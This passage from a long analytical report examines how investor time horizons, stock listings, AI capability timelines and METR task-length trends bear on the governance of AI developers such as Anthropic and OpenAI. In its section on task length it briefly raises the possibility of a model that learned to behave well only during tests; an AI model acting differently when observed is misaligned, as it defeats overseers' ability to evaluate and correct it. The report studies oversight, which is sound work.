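Venture funds are normally partnerships that last about ten years, plus a year or two if their backers agree. They buy most of their stakes in the first half of that period, so a fund that buys a stake in its fifth year has about five years to sell it. Fund managers also start raising their next fund well before the current one ends, and a recent rise in the value of their holdings helps them raise it. They can therefore wait years for a company to become profitable and still want its valuation to rise at every funding round.

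GIC, one of Anthropic's investors, can wait longer. It judges itself mainly on its return over rolling 20-year periods.

Amazon and Google have no fixed date for selling their Anthropic shares, and they also earn money from its use of their chips. But they must include changes in the estimated value of such holdings in their reported profits. *Anthropic's S-1*, a profile by the share-trading company Augment, cites a *Fortune* report that about half of both companies' recent AI profit gains came from these changes. So even a partner that never intends to sell can care about the next valuation.

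An investor's own financial troubles can also shorten its time horizon. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX owned about 8% of Anthropic when it went bankrupt, and its estate needed cash for creditors. In 2024 the estate sold shares from that stake for a reported $884 million. An 8% stake in Anthropic was worth about $89 billion at the November 2026 offering price, although later share issues would have reduced the estate's percentage.

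Employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company lets them. Forge, a marketplace for private companies' shares, notes that Anthropic warned against transfers made without its approval. The usual opportunity is a tender offer, in which investors buy employees' shares at a set price during a short window. An employee who expects a tender offer in six months has good reason to care about the company's valuation at that time.

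### What a listing changes

A listing lets shareholders sell on any trading day, but some must first wait out a lock-up, in which existing holders promise not to sell for a set period. This is customarily 180 days, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that Anthropic was considering a longer lock-up.

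Anthropic decided to release shares in stages. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), staff and non-founder directors and officers could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) adds that the filing capped these sales at 10% of the group's locked-up securities. Four more releases, from 15 December to 2 February, bring the shares available for trading to about 2.75 billion, compared with 1.127 billion sold in the offering. Another 1.7 billion become available on the second full trading day after the annual results, and more after each later set of results.

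Many holders will therefore get their first chance to sell just after the company reports its profits, which gives them a reason to want a good quarter. Employees may also have learned from Cerebras, an AI chipmaker that listed six months before Anthropic. The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reports that Cerebras's shares had fallen sharply since the listing, so staff who had kept theirs saw them lose value.

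The buyers also change when a company lists. Traders exchanged 857 million Anthropic shares on the first day, equal to about three quarters of the offering. The price opened at $111.50 on the Wednesday and closed at $88.30 on the Friday, a fall of 21%. Managers of a listed company see its valuation change throughout the trading day, rather than every few months as they would at a private company.

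*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Shai Bernstein, 2015) compares companies that completed a stock market listing with companies that filed for one and withdrew. Companies that list differ from those that stay private, so Bernstein used market falls after filing as a more or less random reason to withdraw. Listing reduced the quality of a company's own inventions by about 40%, measured by how often later patents cited them. Some of the best inventors left, and those who stayed produced less original work. The companies also hired new inventors and bought more technology from outside, so the overall effect on innovation is less clear. For an AI developer, the departures matter most, because its safety work depends on a fairly small number of researchers.

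### The short-termism debate

Critics of stock markets have long argued that impatient shareholders make managers neglect the future. One objection is that a share price already reflects expected future profits, so it should fall when managers sacrifice those profits. Jeremy Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) answers this objection with a model in which managers care about today's share price as well as long-run value. They can raise this year's profit at the expense of later years in ways investors cannot see. Investors have to estimate the company's value from its profit, so a higher profit raises the price.

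Suppose a manager can add $1 to this year's profit by giving up $1.20 next year. Investors expect part of any improvement to last, so each unexpected dollar of profit raises the company's market value by $5. The manager gains from this trade if today's share price makes up more than about 4% of what the manager cares about. Investors in the model know that managers behave this way and discount reported profits accordingly. Investors are not fooled on average, but a manager who stopped would report lower profits, and they would conclude that the business had weakened.

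An AI developer could bring revenue forward by cutting its safety tests short, but this would add to later risk. Outsiders also find it hard to tell a cautious delay from a failed training run, so the share price may fall in either case.

Some evidence suggests that managers respond to such pressure. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). About 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet a profit target, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if it meant a small loss in value.

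In *The Influence of Institutional Investors on Myopic R&D Investment Behavior* (1998), Brian Bushee studied American companies from 1983 to 1994, focusing on those whose profits were heading for a small decline that they could reverse by cutting research spending. He sorted institutional investors by how they traded. Transient holders owned small stakes in many companies, sold them quickly and tended to buy after good news. Dedicated holders kept large stakes for a long time, and quasi-indexers held many small stakes but seldom traded.

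One study found that companies with more institutional owners were less likely to cut research, except where transient holders, who trade often, owned an unusually large part of the company. Those companies were more likely to cut it. This suggests that the mix of institutions matters more than their total stake. The study does not prove that transient holders caused the cuts, because they may have picked companies whose managers already focused on quarterly profits.

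Mark Roe, a law professor, doubts that any of this has much effect on the economy as a whole. In *Missing the Target* (2022), he notes that American research spending kept rising through the decades in which short-termism was supposedly getting worse. Investment in buildings and machines did weaken after the 2008 financial crisis, but it also weakened in countries where stock markets have less influence on companies. Shareholders can invest the cash they receive from large companies in younger companies. Steven Kaplan, a finance professor, adds that if companies had been sacrificing their future since the 1980s, their profits should have suffered by now, and they have not.

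Evidence from AI gives Roe's argument some support. The economist Basil Halperin, interviewed in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), estimates that the payments that make up a share's value arrive after 10 or 20 years on average. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion at its offering price although it was making an operating loss, so they were paying for distant profits.

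Roe and Bushee could both be right, because an effect that is small across the whole economy can still be large for particular decisions. Stein's model suggests that these are decisions whose benefits investors cannot easily see. Investors can see data centres and rising sales, and may wait years for them to pay off, but they cannot easily see an accident that a safety delay prevented. They could therefore be very patient about a developer's spending on computing power but impatient about safety delays.

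### A delay that costs 3%

An invented example shows how much the horizon can matter. A developer worth 100 faces a 2% chance each year of a disaster that would make its shares worthless. Delaying to improve its safeguards would cost it 3% of its value at once but cut the yearly chance to 1%. For simplicity, the company's value does not otherwise change, there is no interest, and later buyers of the shares ignore the risk.

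An investor who sells after *n* years can expect 97 × 0.99ⁿ with the delay and 100 × 0.98ⁿ without it.

| Years until sale | Expected value with the delay | Expected value without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| 3 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| 5 | 92.2 | 90.4 |
| 10 | 87.7 | 81.7 |

The one-year holder loses 2 from the delay, the three-year holder breaks even, and the five-year holder gains almost 2. Since they agree on all the facts, their disagreement comes only from selling at different times.

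Suppose the one-year holder sells to someone who knows the risk and will keep the shares for four more years. This buyer puts the company's chance of surviving those years at 96.1% with the delay and 92.2% without it, and offers a price that reflects those odds. The first holder's expected proceeds are then 97 × 0.99 × 0.961, or 92.2, with the delay, and 98 × 0.922, or 90.4, without it. These are the same as the five-year holder's figures, so the one-year holder also wants the delay. If the next buyer plans to sell to another informed buyer, the same reasoning applies, and a long chain of short-term owners will make the same choice as one permanent owner.

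Reliable information about risk can therefore partly substitute for patient investors, so published test results and outside evaluations are useful to shareholders as well as to the public. But a buyer would have to tell a 2% risk from a 1% risk, and nobody can yet measure the risks of a new AI model that finely. A buyer who suspects that the developer's own estimate is too optimistic will not pay much more because of it.

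### Harm that no owner pays for

A disaster can also harm people outside the company. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only what they invested. If a developer causes more damage than it can pay for, the victims bear the rest.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion could cause an accident that would wipe it out and do $1 trillion of harm to other people. A $3 billion precaution would make the accident one percentage point less likely, which is worth $1 billion to the shareholders and $10 billion to everyone else. Shareholders who care only about their returns should refuse it, whether they plan to hold for a week or forever, and even if they know the exact odds. Longer horizons and better information bring investors closer to maximising the company's value, but a company can maximise its value and still leave the public underprotected.

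### When a horizon affects conduct

Impatient shareholders change what a company does only if they have some way to influence it. A trader who wants Anthropic to skip a safety test has almost no say in who sits on the board, because the founders and the trust choose the directors. The trader can sell, but a lower share price pressures the company only indirectly, by reducing the value of staff pay and making it more expensive to raise money. A company with plenty of cash and loyal staff can withstand that pressure for some time.

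Investors can also impose a short time horizon by contract, as OpenAI's investors did in 2024 when they set a two-year deadline for the company to restructure. That deadline probably mattered more to OpenAI than how long any investor planned to hold the shares.

A controlling owner's long horizon has a large effect, but not necessarily a good one for outsiders. A founder who never plans to sell may race harder than a venture fund would, since a dominant position is worth most to whoever will hold it longest. A sovereign fund may put its own country's interests first. In the tobacco industry, Philip Morris's most patient shareholders did best from a product that killed many of its customers. Jeremy Siegel calculated in *The Future for Investors* (2005) that the company had returned more since 1957 than any other surviving member of the original S&P 500.

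### Owners of a little of everything

Some scholars think diversified investors can bring shareholders' interests closer to the public's. A large index fund owns part of nearly every listed company, so when one company harms the others, the fund bears some of the loss. James Hawley and Andrew Williams called such investors universal owners in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000). *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020), by the law professor Madison Condon, applies the idea to climate change and argues that a fund could gain overall by pressing oil companies to cut emissions, even though this would reduce those companies' profits.

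A fund that owns 5% of every listed company could lose money when an AI developer releases a model early. If the release earned the developer $10 billion and cost other listed companies $30 billion, say through cyberattacks, the fund would gain $0.5 billion on the developer and lose $1.5 billion on the rest, so it should oppose the release. An investor who owned only the developer's shares would support it.

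But the fund's managers have little to gain from a fight. If they charge 0.03% of assets a year, saving the fund $1 billion brings them an extra $300,000 a year, from which they would have to pay for experts and campaigns. They would probably also lose any vote at Meta, SpaceX or Anthropic, where founders hold most of the votes. Roberto Tallarita, the critic of OpenAI's structure, argues in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023) that directors and fund managers have legal duties to particular companies and funds, which make it hard to sacrifice one company's profits for the sake of an investor's other holdings.

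Even a fund that could overcome all this would count only the harm that lowers share prices. If AI moved income from wages to profits, the fund would gain while many people became poorer. It would also gain if rival developers competed less on price. Diversified owners might well help prevent cyberattacks or financial crises, which hurt many companies at once, but they are much less likely to oppose harms that fall mainly on people who own few shares.

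### Whether investors price transformative AI

The informed buyers in the delay example would have to account for transformative AI when deciding what to pay. Interest rates may be the best evidence of whether investors do. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would rise if people expected AI either to make them much richer soon or to kill them. In both cases people would have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

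A standard formula for this is the Ramsey rule, *r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*. Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer. If *ρ* is 1%, *γ* is 1, growth is 2% and the chance of extinction is zero, the rate is 3%. With growth of 30%, which Chow and colleagues use as their threshold for transformative AI, the rate would be 31%. With 2% growth and a 10% yearly chance of extinction, it would be 13%.

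They prefer interest rates to share prices as a gauge because the effect on shares is ambiguous. Faster growth raises companies' future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today, and extinction would make shares worthless. To test the link between growth and rates, they used inflation-linked bonds from four countries and long-term inflation forecasts for 89 countries. Higher expected growth was associated with higher long-term real rates. None of the data comes from an economy growing at close to 30%, so the argument relies on the theory holding far outside past experience.

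Long-term real rates were low when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a 2023 forum post. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. Rates have since risen. In March 2026 Halperin told the Mercatus Center that the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in at least 20 years but still within historical norms. By August it was around 3% (Robertson 2026, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*). The ten-year real rate was 2.95% on 3 December (Lange 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*).

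These rates are far below 31%, but that comparison assumes that investors are certain. Suppose instead that they see a probability *p* that within *h* years they will be either dead or too rich to need money. An *h*-year bond then loses a fraction *p* of its value, so its yearly yield rises by about −ln(1 − *p*)/*h*. For a ten-year bond, a probability of 50% adds about 7 percentage points and a probability of 20% adds a little over 2. A ten-year rate of 2.95% is therefore hard to reconcile with a general belief that such an outcome is more likely than not by 2036. It is consistent with a probability of 20% if the rate would otherwise have been below 1%.

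It is unclear whether AI has contributed to the recent rise in interest rates. Robertson reports that investors and analysts blame heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, against $108 billion in all of 2025. Borrowing to build data centres can raise rates even if no one expects 30% growth. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits instead, because long-term yields barely moved when AI shares fell in early November. But MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) reports that yields fell during an AI sell-off in October, so neither episode settles the question.

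Studies have found that interest rates fell around AI releases, the opposite of what the theory predicts. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), whose July 2026 version covers 30 major model releases, found that long-term government bond yields fell around the release dates. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and lasted about six weeks. It was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) studied the natural rate, the real interest rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. The natural rate has risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but the paper's estimates of it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day windows around AI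 releases.

The simplest reading is that investors took each release as a sign of slower consumption growth or a lower risk of extreme outcomes. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have had to cut expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, which they regard as large. Other explanations are consistent with investors being optimistic. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In models of this kind, the gains go mainly to people who own risky assets, and the households that buy safe bonds expect to have less to spend. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also doubt that lower yields mean lower expectations of growth. Kung and colleagues suggest that AI would improve the government's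 finances and so make its bonds safer.

An earlier reply, Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), objected that "economic growth" is not really one thing. The kind of growth could indeed matter. For example, if growth brought treatments that added decades to life, people might want to save more to afford those treatments.

Together, the replies weaken the case for using interest rates as a forecasting tool. A jump to 15% would clearly have signaled a change, but moderate rates are compatible with several beliefs about AI. Halperin claims only that financial markets do not seem to be predicting transformative change soon "with any strong degree of confidence". Even that casts doubt on the idea of an informed buyer, at least for risks that only very capable models would create.

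Andrews and Farboodi show that the relative price of two assets that pay out on the same date depends only on futures in which money still has value. Fear of human extinction should therefore lower the share prices of a reckless developer and a careful rival by the same proportion. Investors have a financial reason to pay less for shares in a company that risks lawsuits, bans or survivable accidents, but no such reason to single out the company most likely to cause extinction.

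If investors came to expect transformative AI soon and interest rates rose as Chow and colleagues predict, investors would also care less about a developer's distant profits. At a real rate of 3%, $100 due in ten years is worth about $74 today, compared with about $39 at 10%. An investor once willing to wait ten years for the benefits of a safety delay would then have much less reason to wait.

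## Timelines for transformative AI

How long a governance structure has to last depends on when transformative AI arrives, and informed people differ on that by more than a decade. Some forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches humans across the full range of mental abilities, while others forecast superintelligence, defined as AI that clearly exceeds every human expert.

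Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* reports the forecast of Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) covers the forecast of Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave his own forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) and hosted the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) includes a forecast by Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation in September.

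| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | One in three within a year, if nobody slows down |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Hassabis | Human-level AI across a broad range of abilities | Within two to three years |
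| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Opinions about when transformative AI will arrive are changing quickly. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel's estimate shortened after AI models solved a series of famous mathematical problems, because Patel thinks much AI research consists of similar problems, with clear goals and checkable answers. Erdil doubts that AI models could keep speeding up AI research for long on a fixed supply of chips. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes an intermediate view, expecting full automation of AI research much sooner than before but thinking a shortage of computing power could still limit what follows.

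Recent experience favours forecasts of shorter timelines. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and forecasters with strong records in geopolitics underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies, who have an obvious interest in sounding optimistic, overestimated it only slightly. However, 18 months is a short record, and it cannot show when progress will slow.

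Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect capabilities to improve quickly. But they argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that people and organisations change more slowly, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. The difference between the pace of capabilities and the pace of effects matters less to a guardian than to an economist, because a guardian has to decide about a dangerous model when it exists, even if most companies take ten years to adopt it.

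### Board meetings and doubling times

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs models on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's "time horizon" as the length of task, in human working time, that the model is expected to complete half the time. "Task length" is a clearer name here because "time horizon" is also an investment term.

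*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of tasks that AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for the best public models.

| Interval | Length | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| METR's testing of one model | At least one to two weeks | 1.1-fold over two weeks |
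| Between quarterly board meetings | 3 months | 1.8-fold |
| Vacancy on Anthropic's board, May to early October 2026 | About 5 months | 2.6-fold |
| Between annual shareholder meetings | 12 months | Tenfold |
| Deadline that OpenAI's 2024 investors set for restructuring | 24 months | About 100-fold |

At one meeting, a board might discuss a model that can do 27-hour tasks, and at the next, a model that can do 48-hour tasks. A year after the first meeting, models would be able to do tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

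Boards can meet more often in an emergency, and OpenAI's 2023 crisis was over within a week. Trustee searches, shareholder votes and lawsuits are harder to speed up because many people have to agree or a court has to act.

However, the trend cannot guide long-term planning. Over seven years, the period the Council of Institutional Investors proposed for SpaceX's ten-vote shares, the formula gives an increase from 27 hours to more than 140,000 years of full-time work. Either the trend will slow long before then or the measure will become meaningless.

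### What task length leaves out

The doubling time is more reliable than the task length estimated for any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's task length by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even with a 10% error in the doubling time, task length would grow about eightfold to thirteenfold a year, which is very fast for a board to keep up with.

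*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks. Tenfold growth in task length does not mean that models have become ten times better or ten times harder to oversee.

The tasks also favour work that a computer can mark. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had accelerated on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on other work may not have sped up as much. Models do worse at tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are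 Wrong* (2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

Someone overseeing a model usually needs it to succeed far more than half the time. A success curve like METR's has the form *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks. If *h* is 27 hours and *b* is 1, the model reaches 98% reliability only on tasks shorter than about 33 minutes. This value of *b* is only illustrative, and METR's tests contain too few tasks to measure reliability of 99% or more.

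METR (2026) also warned that doubling task length does not double automation. A model may need half as many corrections, but each may take longer because the mistakes are more complicated. A board's ability to oversee the work also depends on whether anyone can check the result. A month's work that ends in a computer-checked proof may need little supervision, while an hour's work on company strategy may be very hard to assess. Overseers can also use AI models themselves. Oversight might therefore become harder much more slowly than task length grows, or it might become harder suddenly, for example if a model learned to behave well only during tests.

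### Why today's structure may be the one that counts

If transformative AI is close, powers that a guardian will receive later may be worth little. This argument has three premises:

1. A few decisions about the first transformative models will matter far more than the rest.
2. Developers may face those decisions within two or three years.
3. A guardian can use only the powers it has at the time.

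Together, these forecasts imply that a future power should be discounted by the chance that it arrives too late. On Kokotajlo's forecast, a power that starts in January 2029 would more likely than not start after the arrival of AI more competent than any expert. On Erdil's, the chance of this is about one in five, which is still a high failure rate for a safeguard. Anthropic took this kind of risk when it gave board seats to its trust in stages.

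Future powers can influence conduct before they take effect. A chief executive who knows that a guardian will choose most of the board next year has a reason not to antagonise it this year, but also a reason to settle contentious matters before it gains that power. The guardian could later dismiss the chief executive or cancel a project, but it could not recall a model whose weights the company had published.

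The first premise is also open to doubt. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that society will adopt AI slowly, important decisions about who may use it and who benefits could continue for decades, and powers that take effect late would still apply to many of those decisions.

Companies can also change their structures faster than the argument implies. OpenAI restructured within about a year of its October 2024 funding round, and Anthropic's founders gained their special share as the company prepared to go public. If companies can create or weaken a guardian's powers in a few months, their current structures may no longer be in force when transformative AI arrives.

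### Reputation with little time left

Developers make many promises that no court would enforce, and they keep them partly because breaking them would lose trust. Suppose that breaking a safety promise immediately gains a developer 10 units of benefit, but that it then loses 3 units a year as customers and recruits go elsewhere. The losses exceed the gain only after three years and four months, so a developer with five years left before transformative AI would lose 15 units and keeps its promise, while one with two years left would lose only 6 and breaks it.

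"Left" here means until the developer no longer cares about its reputation, perhaps because its AI has made it too rich or powerful to need anyone's trust. The argument also assumes that the developer keeps the promise to protect its reputation rather than out of conviction, that the damage to its reputation from a breach builds up over years, and that the gain from a breach does not shrink as that time approaches.

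Nobody knows whether or when such an end will come. If the developer pays 3 in the first year and there is a chance *q* each year that no further payments follow, the expected cost is 3/*q*. The promise holds while *q* is below 30%, which keeps the expected cost above 10. The forecasts in the table suggest a range for *q* if they are treated as chances of reaching this end. Erdil's 20% before 2029 is roughly 10% a year, which gives an expected cost of about 30. A 50% chance over the same period, slightly below Kokotajlo's, gives a cost barely above 10. Christiano's one in three within a year gives a cost of 9, so the developer breaks its promise.

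Game theorists have studied this problem since Reinhard Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978). In Selten's example, a chain store faces a possible competitor in each of 20 towns, one after another. It could start a price war with the early competitors to deter the later ones. But it has no reason to fight in the last town, when nobody is left to deter, and therefore none in the town before, and so on back to the first. Selten still thought a sensible manager would fight until near the end. David Kreps and Robert Wilson, in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), showed how this could be rational if competitors suspect the manager might like fighting.

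Outsiders may not know whether an AI developer's leaders keep promises on principle. Leaders who don't can still gain by acting as if they do until shortly before transformative AI arrives. Years of good conduct would then be weak evidence of what they will do when the stakes are highest.

The loss from a breach need not stay at 3 a year. Governments may watch more closely as models become more powerful, and staff can resign within days. If a breach also brings an immediate penalty *L*, the developer keeps its promise with *n* years left when 3*n* + *L* exceeds 10. With two years left, any *L* above 4 is enough. A guardian who can dismiss the chief executive at once therefore becomes more useful as reputation matters less. A developer that is unsure of winning the race also has more reason to protect its reputation, because it will still need customers if it loses.

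Guardians' incentives change in the same way. Most of the OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 lost their seats, which might make other directors cautious. But directors who expect to make only one more important decision give up little future influence by risking their seats over it.

### Drift on longer timelines

Erdil's median estimate for full automation is about 14 years away, which is long enough for nearly everyone involved to leave. One argument is that drift then becomes the main danger, because a governance structure relies on particular people who believe in its purpose. As those people leave, their successors are on average a little less committed, and the company loosens its rules more often than it tightens them. Even small effects of this kind can matter because they accumulate.

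If each of five trustees has a 15% chance of leaving in any year, an average of 3.6 of the original five will remain after two years and 0.5 after 14. A 5% yearly chance of a seriously damaging change to the rules becomes about 10% over two years and 51% over 14. These percentages are hypothetical, but Paul Christiano has already left Anthropic's trust, and OpenAI went from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation with large outside investors in ten years.

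Successors need not be worse, and new people can restore the independence of a board that has become too friendly with the managers. More time would also let legislators catch up, and a developer that became steadily profitable would depend less on investors.

Drift may also depend less on elapsed time than on how often a company faces pressure to compromise. Each funding round, major contract and model launch is an opportunity to loosen a rule. A company growing as fast as Anthropic may face as many of these in two years as an ordinary company does in ten, so drift could be a serious danger even on short timelines.

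Guardians cannot know whether the timeline will be short or long, and some rules help on one and hurt on the other. Fixed terms for trustees, for example, make slow capture less likely over a long timeline, but on a short one they could replace an experienced trustee with a newcomer a few months before the most important decision.

### When a company needs fewer researchers

OpenAI's staff were able to reverse the board's decision in 2023 because the company could not do without them. If a developer has 1,000 researchers and needs at least 800 to keep its work going, the work stops when 201 leave. If AI models take over enough of the work that the company needs only 200 people, it takes 801 departures to have the same effect, so the company can ignore a much larger protest.

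Developers are already delegating a good deal of research to AI. Patel cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. After three months of work inside the company, METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

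These figures do not mean that Anthropic could lose a quarter of its researchers with no noticeable effect. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. The poor results on METR's judgement tasks also suggest that people are still needed to choose what to study and decide whether an answer is useful.

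Automation might give some researchers more leverage for a while. If 200 people direct work that once took 1,000, losing 20 of them could seriously disrupt that work. But those 20 would probably be senior people with a lot of stock, and they might be less willing to challenge managers than junior staff were.

If computing power becomes the main limit on research, as Davidson thinks possible, its suppliers would gain influence while staff influence declined. A smaller workforce also has fewer people who might notice and disclose things that managers may prefer to keep quiet.

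If AI automates research, staff would lose power, but this would not always harm a guardian, since OpenAI's staff used their power against its board. Staff would find it harder to overrule the board of a developer that needed few researchers, whether the board was trying to slow the company down or speed it up. Automation therefore makes formal control rights more important. Employees who want a guardian to have stronger powers would do best to ask while the company still needs their work.

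### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

One way to deal with uncertain timelines is to have a right begin or end when AI reaches a certain capability instead of on a set date. Microsoft and OpenAI tried this and later gave it up.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The history begins with Microsoft's first investment in 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some "pre-AGI technologies". The clause let the nonprofit raise money without selling a permanent claim on its most important work.

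OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Lawyers could argue for years about whether a given model meets that definition. According to documents that The Information reported on in 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2023 on a financial test. OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This was easier to measure, but it tied the AGI clause in their contract to investors' returns rather than to what the technology could do.

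The companies revised the terms in October 2025, as Microsoft (2025) announced, and again in April 2026.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Until 2032, including models made after AGI | Until 2032 |
| Exclusivity | Until AGI | None |
| OpenAI's payments of a share of revenue | Until an expert panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, up to a total cap |
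| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or 2030, whichever is first | Not stated in the announcement |

OpenAI would gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft from denying it, so OpenAI's declaration would count only once a panel of independent experts had confirmed it. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and this process had not changed. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that revenue payments would continue "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder reported the same.

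Fixed dates are easy to administer and hard to dispute, but they favour Microsoft if AGI arrives early and OpenAI if it arrives late. Compared with the original clause, Microsoft keeps its licence about four years longer if AGI arrives in 2028, and loses it about eight years sooner if AGI arrives in 2040. The new terms also remove a protection for the nonprofit's mission in the situation it was written for, although the $100 billion test had already weakened that protection.

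A guardian's powers could begin on a fixed date or at a capability threshold, whichever came first. The 2025 terms set a similar rule for when Microsoft's research rights would end. If AI advanced quickly, the threshold would bring the guardian's powers into force before the fixed date. The date would ensure that they began even if people could not agree on whether a model had reached the threshold.

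An imprecise threshold matters less when progress is rapid. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, an error by a factor of 2.3 moves the trigger by about four months. An error by a factor of 33, the gap Naam found at OpenAI, would move it by about a year and a half. The delay would be longer if, as Naam also reports, performance is improving more slowly on real work than on tests.

Agreeing on who does the measuring would be harder. METR could publish its main conclusions about Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it contained information that could help other developers. A guardian would need access to the unredacted evidence to rely safely on such a threshold.

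### Investors who still own shares when it happens

Short-term investors can usually leave distant risks to later owners, but not if transformative AI arrives before they sell. A venture fund with five years left must sell by late 2031, after every date in the table except Erdil's median. Even an investor who plans to sell at the end of 2028 would hold the shares through a period in which Erdil sees a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert.

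This could make such investors more cautious. In the earlier example, a one-year holder opposed a safety delay that cost 3% of the company's value because it cut the yearly risk of disaster only from 2% to 1%. If the delay cut the risk from 10% to 5%, the holder would support it, because a stake worth 100 would have an expected value of 92.2 with the delay and 90 without it.

But the rewards of winning the race would also fall within the holding period. Suppose the developer will be worth 1,000 if it builds transformative AI first and 100 if it does not, and that a delay cuts its chance of being first from 30% to 25%. With the same risks of disaster, the holder expects about 309 with the delay and 333 without it, so the holder again opposes the delay. If rivals also paused and the chance stayed at 30%, the expected value with the delay would be about 352, and the holder would support the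 delay.

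## Nonprofit control at OpenAI

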